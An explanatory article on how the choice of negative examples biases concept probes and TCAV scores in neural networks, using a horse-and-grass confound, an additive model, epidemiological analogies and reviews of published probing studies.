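# Negative controls for concept probes in neural networks

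## Concept probes and the two meanings of "control"

A concept probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the internal activity of a neural network. The concept can be anything people can label in examples, such as stripes in a photograph or the truth of a statement. To build a probe, a researcher collects positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which do not, runs both sets through the network, and fits a rule that tells the two sets of internal states apart. The rule picks up whatever separates the sets, which may include lighting or sentence length as well as the concept. Negative controls, which laboratory scientists and epidemiologists also use, test for this kind of contamination. The researcher looks for an effect where there should be none, and if one appears, something other than the supposed cause must be producing it.

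### Activations and linear probes

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are called its activations. If a layer produces 2,304 numbers, each input corresponds to a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and researchers can study what the layer represents by looking at where the points lie. Each layer of a language model computes one such list for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so a researcher who wants a single point per text has to reduce these lists to one, for instance by taking the last token's list or averaging over all tokens.

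A linear probe gives each input a score:

s = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The weights also define a direction in activation space, the one in which the score rises fastest. This is the concept direction, which researchers who work on images usually call a concept activation vector, or CAV. The constant b shifts the threshold but does not affect the direction.

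Alain and Bengio (2016) gave an early account of the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained the probes without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they fitted a probe after each of sixteen blocks of layers to name the object in the picture, and the error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Their probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to predict, but they pointed out that other labels would work too. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the arguments for using simple probes like these, including the worry that a more complex classifier may infer features that the network does not use.

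### Three ways to find the direction

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Fitting the model means choosing the w and b that make the examples' actual labels most probable.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two sets. Let t be +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. Each example has a loss of max(0, 1 − t(w · a + b)), which is zero once the example is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the size of w. The concept direction is the vector perpendicular to the boundary. Linear SVMs are the most common way to compute a CAV, according to *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022).

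Difference of means requires no search. One averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The three methods can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a hypothetical case. Suppose a language model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. The other feature varies from statement to statement but is equally common among true and false ones, so it cancels out of the difference of means, which points along truth. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from truth, because the tilt reduces the scatter that the other feature adds to the scores and so separates true from false statements more cleanly.

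Pahde and colleagues measured this tilt in image networks. They inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped body parts on synthetic birds. Since they had each picture both with and without the change, they could compute the direction in which it moved the activations. At every layer they tested, the difference of means was closer to this true direction than the SVM's direction was, even though the SVM separated positives from negatives better.

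Difference of means, however, cancels out the other feature only if that feature is equally common in both sets, which depends on the negative examples the researcher picked.

### A horse probe that might be a grass probe

Suppose someone wants a probe for horses. The positive examples are photographs of horses, 90% of them taken on grass. The negative examples are random photographs of streets and rooms, 10% of which show grass. Grass is a confound, meaning an attribute that is distinct from the concept but correlated with it in the examples. A probe whose score depends on grass alone classifies 90% of these pictures correctly.

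Researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The grass-only probe reaches 0.90, so many people would take it for a decent horse probe.

Even a perfect AUROC would not show that a probe measures only the concept. Klein (2026) proves this in *Decodability Is Not Validity* with two scores, one equal to the concept T and the other equal to T + αN, where N is the confound and α is between 0 and 1. If T is the presence of a horse, N is the presence of grass and α = 0.5, the four kinds of picture score as follows.

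| Picture | Score T (horse only) | Score T + 0.5N (horse and grass) |
|---|---|---|
| Horse on grass | 1 | 1.5 |
| Horse in a stable | 1 | 1 |
| Empty meadow | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every picture with a horse above every picture without one, so both have an AUROC of exactly 1. But adding grass to a picture raises the second score half as much as adding a horse does. Testing on new pictures from the same collection does not reveal this difference, because horses and grass go together there too. Detecting it requires measuring how the score changes when the grass changes and the horse does not.

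Marks and Tegmark found a real case of this in language models. They trained probes on text that stated no facts to distinguish the most likely final token from the hundredth most likely, so the probes measured plausibility. The probes still accurately separated true from false statements about the meaning of Spanish words, where truth and plausibility correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on other sets of statements, especially where truth and plausibility diverge. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Someone who tested the probes only on the Spanish words could have concluded that they measured truth.

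### TCAV: from a direction to a claim about the model

The methods described so far don't use the network's own output. The best-known method that does is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for questions like "how much do stripes matter when this network recognises a zebra?"

The analyst first picks a layer and gathers a positive set, such as photographs of striped objects, and a negative set of random photographs. A few dozen positive examples can be enough; Kim and colleagues used 30 images from a search engine in some experiments. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is the normal vector of the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1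 and pointing to the striped side.

The next step uses the rest of the network. Write f(x) for the activations that picture x produces at the chosen layer, and h for the function by which the later layers turn activations into the raw score for "zebra". The analyst takes a zebra photograph, nudges its activations a tiny distance ε along v, and records how fast the zebra score changes. This rate is the directional derivative:

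S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h gives how strongly the zebra score responds to each activation, so S(x) is the dot product of ∇h and the "striped" direction. If S(x) is positive, a small step in that direction raises the zebra score for that photograph.

The last step repeats this for every photograph in the zebra class and counts:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

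If 80 of 100 photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of S(x), so a weak positive influence in every photograph produces a higher score than a strong one in half of them. Kim and colleagues add a significance test that repeats the procedure with many random negative sets and keeps only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5.

### What a score tracks and what the model uses

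TCAV combines two questions that are easy to confuse: what the probe's score tracks in the input (horses or grass, for example), and whether the network relies on the probe's direction when it computes its output. Belinkov calls the gap between these questions a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe after the network and separately from it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the network's task, but a probe could still learn to read it from the activations, so a layer can contain information that the network doesn't use.

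Marks and Tegmark compared probes' accuracy with their influence on the model's outputs. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and checked whether the model now labelled them true. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, with probes built from statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two classified about equally well. In the 70-billion version, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds all its probes by difference of means and gives influence on outputs as the reason. It computes accuracy with a statistically corrected version of the direction but uses the raw version for everything else, so its accuracy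 figures do not describe the direction used in the rest of its analysis.

A direction's influence on a model's output does not show that it represents the concept it is named after, either. In the same 13-billion-parameter model, the plausibility direction, again computed by difference of means, scored 0.70 at making the model treat false statements as true, almost as high as the direction built from true and false statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because the test statements were the ones about Spanish words, for which plausibility and truth nearly coincide.

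Mislabelling a direction also makes its TCAV score misleading. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, generated pictures of coloured shapes in which only triangles were red, and trained a network on classes that included "striped triangles". Colour is irrelevant to that class, but TCAV gave red a high score. The network had recognised all 2,374 striped-triangle pictures in the test set, so it probably was not relying on red. The score was high because the direction for red also partly represented "triangle". A direction's influence on the output is hard to interpret without knowing what the direction represents, so the main subject here is what a score tracks.

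### Comparison subjects and tests that should find nothing

Epidemiologists use the word "control" for two different things, and both have a counterpart in work on probes.

In a case-control study, researchers compare how common a past exposure was among people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls). *Population versus hospital controls for case-control studies on cancers in Chinese hospitals* concerns research on green tea and cancer in which the controls could be residents of the region or hospital patients with other illnesses. A register of residents may not represent the people who would go to that hospital if they fell ill, and patients with other diseases may have unusual levels of the exposure under study. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* warns that if cases and controls differ in something besides the disease, the study can miss a real association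 or find a spurious one.

Negative examples are the controls in this sense. The positive examples correspond to the cases and the activations to the exposure, because the researcher knows the labels beforehand and looks for what differs. This analogy is drawn here and is not a published result, and it is loose in one respect. According to *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, controls should be people who could have developed the disease. An epidemiologist can therefore at least ask which population the cases came from. Horse photographs from a search engine have no obvious source population, so the researcher has to decide what to compare horses with.

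A negative control, by contrast, is a whole comparison that should come out null. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, trace the idea to laboratory experimenters who leave out the key ingredient and check that the effect disappears. In epidemiology, researchers replace either the exposure or the outcome with a variable that has no causal link to the other but is open to the same biases. For example, they look for a benefit of influenza vaccination before the influenza season has started. Political scientists and economists use a similar method, the placebo test, which *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes as a check for an association that should be absent. The "control tasks" of the probing literature, which give a probe random labels to learn, are also negative controls.

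For the horse probe, a negative control could compare empty meadows with empty streets. Neither shows a horse, so a sound probe should rank them at random, with an AUROC near 0.5. A clearly higher value means that grass, or something that comes with grass, is affecting the score. Bots and colleagues insist that a negative control share the bias as well as lack the causal link. A comparison of kitchens with offices contains no horses, but it also contains no grass, so a null result there would not show that the probe ignores grass in meadows.

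The same photograph can serve in either role. Adding empty meadows to the negative examples changes the direction, because it weakens the link between grass and the label. If the researcher instead holds the meadows back until the probe is finished, they leave the direction unchanged and can reveal its reliance on grass. When a probe trained with empty meadows gives new ones low scores, the remedy for grass has worked. Fences and saddles also appear around horses and need their own tests.

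## How the negative set shapes the direction

A small model of the activations shows how much the share of negative examples with grass tilts a horse probe's direction. It also shows why the probe's score can still rise with grass when grass is equally common in the positive and negative sets.

### An additive model

Suppose that a picture's activations at some layer are a sum of four parts:

h = m + T·a + N·b + noise

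The vector m is common to all pictures. T is 1 if the picture shows a horse and 0 if it does not, and N is defined the same way for grass. The vectors a and b are what a horse and grass add to the activations. The noise averages to zero and is unrelated to T and N.

Let p1 be the share of positive examples that show grass and p0 the share of negative examples that do. The average positive activation is then m + a + p1·b, and the average negative activation is m + p0·b. Subtracting gives the difference of means:

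w = a + (p1 − p0)·b

The common part m cancels, but grass cancels only if p1 equals p0. If δ is the gap between the two rates, then w = a + δb.

Now let a and b have length 1 and stand at right angles, and suppose that 80% of the horse photographs show grass. The angle between w and the true horse direction a is then arctan δ. Three negative sets give three directions from the same horse photographs:

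| Negative examples | p0 | δ | Tilt of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random streets and rooms | 0.1 | 0.7 | 35° towards grass |
| Matched, grass as common as among the horses | 0.8 | 0 | none |
| Empty meadows only | 1.0 | −0.2 | 11° away from grass |

When all the negatives are meadows, grass is more common in the negatives than in the positives. The score therefore falls when grass appears, and a horse in a stable scores higher than a horse in a field. How far the direction tilts also depends on how strongly the network represents the confound. If grass moved the activations twice as far as a horse did, the random negatives would tilt the direction by 54 degrees.

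The direction depends on the negative set even without the additive model. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that the expected difference of means is the mean of the concept distribution minus the mean of the non-concept distribution, and they call the choice of non-concept distribution "rather arbitrary". They also manipulated a CAV to push the TCAV sensitivities of chosen classes towards a chosen sign. Because this was a deliberate worst case, it does not show how much an ordinary choice of negatives changes a TCAV score.

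Several other methods depend on the negative set in the same way. *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the mean of all examples instead of the mean of the negatives, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, approaches the same direction when the penalty is heavy. In *SwordBench* (2026), the cosines between the directions from FastCAV, difference of means and PatternCAV were above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

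Collecting more examples of the same kind does not remove the tilt. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the random variation from drawing n negatives shrinks as 1/n, but δb does not change. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) saw something similar in *Probing the Probes*, where increasing the training set from 10 to 250 pictures per class made their logistic regression probes more accurate but not their difference-of-means probes. They attribute this to averaging. If a background feature appears in 99 of 100 positive pictures, the one exception hardly changes the mean.

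The negative set can also change the direction itself, because it determines what the concept is compared with. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes two differences, positive text minus negative text and positive text minus text without sentiment. Both might be called "positive sentiment", but they are different vectors, and neither is a biased version of the other.

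Another simplification is that grass adds the same vector whether or not a horse is present. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) drops this assumption for language models. It models an answer's activations as the sum of a part shared by all answers to that question, a part for whether the answer is correct, a part for the model's own judgement of the answer, and an interaction between correctness and judgement. Subtracting an incorrect answer's activations from those of a correct answer to the same question cancels the shared part. If both answers received the same judgement, the judgement part also cancels, but the interaction remains.

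The same thing happens to the horse probe if a horse adds a vector a, plus an extra vector d when it is on grass. Matched negatives then give a + p1·d, the average effect of a horse over a collection in which a share p1 = 80% of pictures show grass. A researcher who matched on a different share of grass would get a different direction, with no confounding in either case.

### When the two directions overlap

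If a and b are not at right angles, matching the rates is not enough. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, with both vectors still of length 1. Adding a horse to a picture raises the score w · h by w · a = 1 + δc. Adding grass raises it by w · b = c + δ. The effect of grass relative to that of a horse is therefore

(c + δ) / (1 + δc)

The ratio equals δ when the horse and grass directions are at right angles (c = 0), and c when the negatives are matched (δ = 0). The bias therefore has two sources, the researcher's choice of examples (δ) and the network itself (c). If c is 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, grass has 83% of a horse's effect with random negatives, still 30% with matched negatives, and 11% with only meadows as negatives.

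As with Klein's two scores, the AUROC does not show this. Without noise, it is 1 for all three negative sets, because a horse without grass still scores (1 − c)(1 − δ) higher than grass without a horse.

In principle, a researcher could cancel the overlap by making grass more common among the negatives than among the positives, since the ratio is zero when δ = −c. In the example this would require p0 = 1.1, which is impossible, so 11% is the lowest ratio that any choice of negatives can achieve with these positives. Where cancellation is possible, it produces the direction a − cb, which is no longer the horse direction.

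The best w therefore depends on whether it will be used to add a concept or to detect it. To add "horse" to the activations, w has to point along a, but to detect horses with a score that doesn't change with grass, w has to be perpendicular to b. One vector can do both only if a and b are perpendicular (c = 0), and c has to be measured for each pair of concept and confound.

### Weighting by the inverse covariance

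Many classifiers use more than the two means. A standard example is Fisher's linear discriminant:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each activation varies, and how much each pair varies together, among examples with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class differ widely. As *FastCAV* points out, this gives the plain difference of means if the within-class variation is equal in all directions. Logistic regression and SVMs optimise other quantities, but within-class variation affects their directions too.

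In the additive model, grass contributes to this scatter because some horse pictures have it and others do not. Let v be the variance of N within a class, averaged over the two classes, and let the noise have variance σ² in every direction. For a and b at right angles, Fisher's direction is proportional to

a + δ · σ²/(σ² + v) · b

With random negatives, v is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.9, which is 0.125. If σ² is also 0.125, the weight on grass halves and the tilt drops from 35 to 19 degrees. If σ² is only 0.01, the tilt is about 3 degrees. So a classifier can largely correct for a badly chosen negative set if grass varies within the classes and the noise is small. If every horse stands on grass and no negative example shows grass, v is 0 and the correction disappears, because nothing in the training data distinguishes horses from grass.

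The classifier also reduces the effect of the overlap, but its direction is a less accurate description of what a horse adds to the activations. With matched negatives, c = 0.3 and σ² = 0.01, the difference of means points exactly along a, and grass has 30% of the effect of a horse on its score. Fisher's direction cuts this to about 2%, which makes it a better horse detector, but it points 16 degrees away from a.

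The covariance has to be estimated, which is difficult when a layer has thousands of activations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* first reduces 2,304 activations to the 200 directions along which the data vary most, then computes the correction in that smaller space. A classifier trained on very few examples may have too little information to make the correction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic regression and difference of means gave almost identical directions when trained on 10 examples, but clearly different ones when trained on 50.

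### Patterns and filters

Pahde and colleagues distinguish a filter, which is a classifier's weight vector, from a pattern, which is the direction along which the activations change with the concept. They took the distinction from research on brain imaging, where people had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. Predicting the label from the activations gives the filter, while predicting each activation from the label gives the pattern. With two labels, the pattern is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes.

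The simplest example from Pahde and colleagues has no confound. If one activation is measured on a scale ten times larger, the concept's effect on it and the corresponding entry of the pattern both become ten times larger. Unpenalised logistic regression instead divides that activation's weight by ten, because a smaller weight on larger numbers gives the same prediction. Rescaling the activations before training reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues say that people who compute CAVs commonly skip this step.

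They then simulated two-dimensional activations in which the concept lies along one axis and an unrelated signal runs diagonally. As in Marks and Tegmark's hypothetical case, the classifier's direction tilted away from the concept. When the unrelated signal is at 45 degrees and other noise is small, Pahde and colleagues' formula puts the direction of least scatter almost 45 degrees from the concept. This tilt can lead to false claims about a model. In a simulation where the model's output did not depend on the concept, the pattern correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, while the filter gave one that varied with the angle of the unrelated signal.

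Patterns also worked better than filters for repairing networks. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with a penalty on sensitivity to the direction of an unwanted feature, such as the timestamps they had added to pictures of skin lesions. If the direction is wrong, this kind of training suppresses the wrong thing. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the evidence for the classification fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54% with the best filter. In ResNet-18, the pattern raised accuracy on timestamped pictures from 54% to 73% but lowered it on clean ones from 84% to 76%, which suggests that the penalty also removed something useful. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar penalty to language models of up to 32 billion parameters.

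Confounds can still distort the pattern. Pahde and colleagues' proof that the pattern is robust to noise assumes that the noise is independent of the label, which means δ = 0 in the additive model. They recommend filters instead for deciding whether a concept is present.

### When the concept alone would be enough

One might expect a classifier to ignore grass if it could recognise every horse without it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can fail even when the concept's own features give 100% accuracy. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

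- The network is fixed, and its activations split into two separate blocks. One holds the features that change when the concept changes, and the other holds the remaining features.
- A linear classifier that uses only the concept block labels every training example correctly.
- Take the best such classifier and the examples closest to its boundary, known as the margin points. The other block alone can also separate the positive margin points from the negative ones.
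- The activations are centred so that the boundary passes through the origin, and training finds the boundary with the widest possible margin, as an SVM does on separable data.

Under these conditions the trained probe always gives some weight to the other block.

The proof rotates the concept-only classifier's weight vector by a small angle θ towards the other block. The rotation reduces each margin point's distance from the boundary by an amount proportional to θ², because 1 − cos θ is approximately θ²/2. It also increases that distance by an amount proportional to θ, because the other block also puts the point on the correct side. For a small enough θ, the increase is larger than the reduction, so every margin point moves further from the boundary. The remaining examples were already further away and stay outside the original margin if the rotation is small enough. The margin therefore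 widens, which means the concept-only classifier does not have the widest margin.

Four invented pictures show how this differs from the bias in the additive model. Each picture has two numbers, the strength of the horse feature followed by the strength of the grass feature, both centred on zero.

| Picture | Horse feature | Grass feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clear horse, no grass | 3 | −0.5 |
| Barely visible horse on grass | 1 | 0.5 |
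| Horse-like statue, no grass | −1 | −0.5 |
| Empty meadow | −3 | 0.5 |

Half of each class shows grass, so the rates match, and the difference of means is (4, 0), a pure horse direction. The horse feature alone also classifies all four pictures correctly, with a margin of 1. But of the two difficult pictures, the barely visible horse has grass and the statue does not. The widest-margin direction is therefore proportional to (1, 0.5), tilted 27 degrees towards grass, with a margin of 1.12. An SVM's direction depends on whether the confound is balanced among the difficult examples, and a researcher who checks only the overall rates would miss an imbalance there.

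The theorem assumes a fixed network, which does not limit it here because researchers train concept probes on fixed networks. The condition on the margin points is more important. The appendix of *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that if the concept block has only one dimension, the probe uses the other block if and only if this condition holds. With many activations and few examples, however, the condition is easy to meet by accident. In a space of ten or more dimensions, a linear classifier can separate ten margin points in general position however they are labeled. The "spurious feature" may then be chance variation rather than a systematic confound.

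The theorem also applies only to widest-margin classifiers, so it doesn't cover difference of means, as the four pictures show. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the widest-margin direction on separable data if it is trained long enough with stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights in small steps. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that Adam, a popular training method, leads to noticeably different solutions. The theorem also doesn't cover probes trained with a penalty or stopped early.

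Kumar and colleagues tested language models without imposing these assumptions. In one experiment, the model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the probe's concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". They fine-tuned the model only on examples without negation words, so the task did not require it to represent such words. They then varied κ, the share of the probe's examples in which the contradiction label and the negation label agree. At κ = 0.5, where the labels are unrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%. Accuracy rose with κ, even though the concept was no easier to read from the model's representations.

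That is the more familiar failure, in which the confound improves accuracy. In a second experiment, with synthetic sentences, the concept was present and the probe reached about 94.5% accuracy at κ = 0.5. As κ rose, the probe relied more on the other feature. This is closer to the theorem, but at 94.5% accuracy the confound could still help, so the experiment does not isolate the case in which it brings no gain.

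The theorem also doesn't give the size of the unwanted weight, which could be negligible. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues provide some evidence on its size from real photographs. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50, using 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each. For each object, they then collected 50 of the probe's false positives and trained a second probe with these as its positive examples. The second horse probe, for instance, was trained without any pictures of horses. On average, the second probes recognised the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original probes, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44.

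Not all of that overlap is background. The pictures wrongly accepted as dogs suggested that the probe responded to features of living animals, and fur is arguably part of what makes a dog recognisable. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of background more directly by putting the objects in front of random scenes. The accuracy of logistic regression fell from 83% to 55%, and that of difference of means fell from 80% to 54%. Cutting and pasting also alters a picture in other ways, which may account for part of the drop. Logistic regression could in principle have discounted the background, but it did hardly better than difference of means. It had only 100 training pictures and far more activations than that, so it had little information about which features vary within a class.

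## Random backgrounds as negative examples

Researchers who build concept probes for images usually draw the negative examples at random from a general collection of photographs, mainly because this takes little work. Someone has to find or label every positive example, and a typical concept in Broden, a collection of pictures with labelled concepts, has only about 50. Random photographs need no concept labels, and datasets such as ImageNet contain huge numbers of them. Kim and colleagues also wanted people with little knowledge of machine learning to be able to test any concept they could illustrate. With random negatives, these people only have to collect pictures of the concept.

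Random photographs sometimes show the concept. If a fraction q of them contain a horse, the difference of means in the additive model becomes (1 − q)a + δb, which shrinks the horse part but leaves the grass part unchanged. With δ = 0.7 and q = 12%, the tilt towards grass rises from 35 to 38.5 degrees. This hardly matters for rare concepts, but it matters for common ones such as "person" or "sky".

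### TCAV's significance test

Random photographs have a second use in TCAV. A classifier trained on any two sets of pictures yields a direction, even if both sets are random, so a TCAV score could come from a direction that means nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore train the direction many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. For stripes and zebras this gives 500 TCAV scores. A two-sided t-test then compares their mean with 0.5, the score of a direction that raises the zebra score in half the photographs and lowers it in the other half:

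t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and k is the number of runs. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They divide by 2, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. An analyst who tries 20 concepts in each of 5 layers does 100 tests and would need a threshold of 0.0005.

Another version of the test uses random photographs as both the positive and negative examples. The analyst trains classifiers to separate one random set from another, computes the TCAV scores of the resulting directions, and uses a two-sample t-test to check whether the concept's scores differ from these. *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for the interpretability library Captum, imports such a test.

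The number of runs suggested in published code is far below 500. The usage example for the TCAV package on PyPI sets the number of random experiments to 2. In a GitHub copy of the code for ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically, the recommended number is more than 20.

The number of runs can determine whether a concept passes the test. Suppose the scores average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and are tested against 0.5. With 20 runs, t is 0.9, which is not significant, but with 500 runs, t is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001. Few directions have an average score of exactly 0.5, so almost any concept will pass with enough runs.

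Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, checked this with pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated. They tested colours for the class "apron" and textures for the class "great white shark" in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. TCAV's t-test gave a significant result in every layer they tried, with or without correction for multiple tests. For the shark, keeping TCAV's scores but replacing the t-test with one based on shuffled labels reduced the rate of significant results from 100% to 60%. Their directions contrasted each colour or texture with the others instead of with random photographs, so the t-test caused the failure, not the negatives. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows for certain whether GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks, but even if it doesn't, a test that every concept passes cannot help an analyst choose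 between concepts.

If the layers after the probe are linear, the gradient is the same for every picture. A direction then raises the zebra score for all zebra photographs or for none, so its TCAV score is either 1 or 0. Random directions score 1 about as often as 0, so their average is about 0.5 even though no single direction scores near that. The 500 directions for one concept share their positive examples, so they are not independent samples of random directions. An accident in those examples can push all 500 scores to 1, which makes the t-test result look overwhelmingly significant.

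The test also misses confounds. If every random set contains less grass than the horse photographs, all 500 directions point partly towards grass, and their scores may agree for that reason. Comparing them with random-against-random directions does not reveal the problem, because two random sets contain grass about equally often. Bots and colleagues require a negative control to share the suspected bias, so by their criterion random-against-random directions control for chance but not for grass. Applying this criterion to TCAV is an extrapolation from epidemiology, not a published result.

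### How many random examples to use

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much a direction changes from one random set to the next in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They hold the n positive examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow without limit. Their main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It makes four assumptions:

- The random examples surround the mean of the positive examples, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction.
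- The classifier's constant term α falls at a rate that offsets the growing imbalance between the two sets, which means that N·e^α approaches a fixed number.
- The weight vector approaches a fixed limit.
- Extremely large activations are rare. This always holds if the activations are bounded.

Under these assumptions, the direction's random deviation from its limit is approximately normal for large N, with a variance proportional to 1/N. The theorem gives the rate of convergence but assumes that the direction converges. Difference of means requires much weaker assumptions. The mean of the positives is constant, so all the variance comes from the mean of the negatives and exactly equals the variance of a single random example divided by N.

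Wenkmann and Garreau then tested models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. At each N between 10 and 300 they computed 50 directions, and they report that the variance falls approximately as 1/N in all these settings. However, the curves they fitted have the form a/N + b, and the constant b is sometimes large. For stripes, zigzags and dots in an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, their curves give these variances:

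| Method | N = 10 | N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

If variance scaled exactly as 1/N, it would fall 30-fold. Difference of means comes close to this, but the SVM, the default in the original TCAV software, keeps most of its variance. One possible reason is that SVM training is itself random, and adding more negatives does not remove that randomness.

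TCAV scores can keep varying even when the direction settles, because they depend only on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity S(x). If S(x) is zero for a zebra photograph along the limiting direction, tiny deviations from that direction make it positive in about half of the runs and negative in the rest, however large N is. Wenkmann and Garreau call such photographs borderline points. Photographs with similar gradients switch sign together, so the score of the whole class can jump. An exact zero should be rare, but a photograph with S(x) close to zero behaves the same way until N is very large.

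In one layer of a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, the fitted variance of the TCAV score levels off at 0.023, which is a standard deviation of about 0.15. An analyst could therefore easily get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend difference of means with as many random examples as the computing budget allows when the goal is a stable direction, for instance to remove a feature from a network. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s. With 2,000 random photographs, this could mean 20 runs of 100. However, the average may converge to a different value than one large run would give. Directions trained on 100 negatives are noisier, so more photographs get the wrong sign, which probably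 moves the average towards 0.5.

### Where the random examples come from

More random examples from the same biased source leave the tilt of the difference of means unchanged, as the additive model showed. Logistic regression has a similar limit. Rearranging two equations from Wenkmann and Garreau's proof gives

β∞ = (n/λ) · (mean of the positives − weighted mean of the negatives)

Here β∞ is the limiting weight vector and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the weighted mean, a negative example with activations z has a weight proportional to e^(β∞·z), so negatives that resemble the positives count for more. If the direction tilts towards grass, the few meadows among the random photographs gain weight, which partly corrects the tilt.

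In the additive model, 10% of the random streets and rooms show grass. If the noise is normal with a variance of 0.125 and the penalty is negligible, the weighted mean of these negatives contains as much grass as if 52% of them showed it. The correction reduces the tilt from 35 degrees to 16, and adding more streets and rooms leaves it at 16.

Training a probe for the same concept on a different image dataset can produce a nearly orthogonal direction. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regression probes on a scene classification network, using images from ADE20k for one set of probes and Pascal for the other. Both datasets have labelled objects. Across 32 concepts, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of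 about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock".

This experiment does not isolate the effect of the negatives, because the positives changed too. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. The background rates also differ, with dogs appearing in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Some of the disagreement must also be sampling noise, since two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would not match perfectly. The cosine between two such probes would be the right baseline for the 0.08. Still, the experiment shows that two directions for a concept can be nearly perpendicular even though each ranks pictures from its own dataset well.

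Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the network's last layer on each probe dataset, using the network's original predictions as labels. The retrained layer matched those predictions 76% of the time with ADE20k and 64% with Pascal, so neither dataset was a close substitute for the training data. For random negatives, their advice would mean drawing from the training data itself. That avoids differences between datasets, but a random sample of the training data may still contain much less grass than the horse photographs do.

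### Texture patches against photographs

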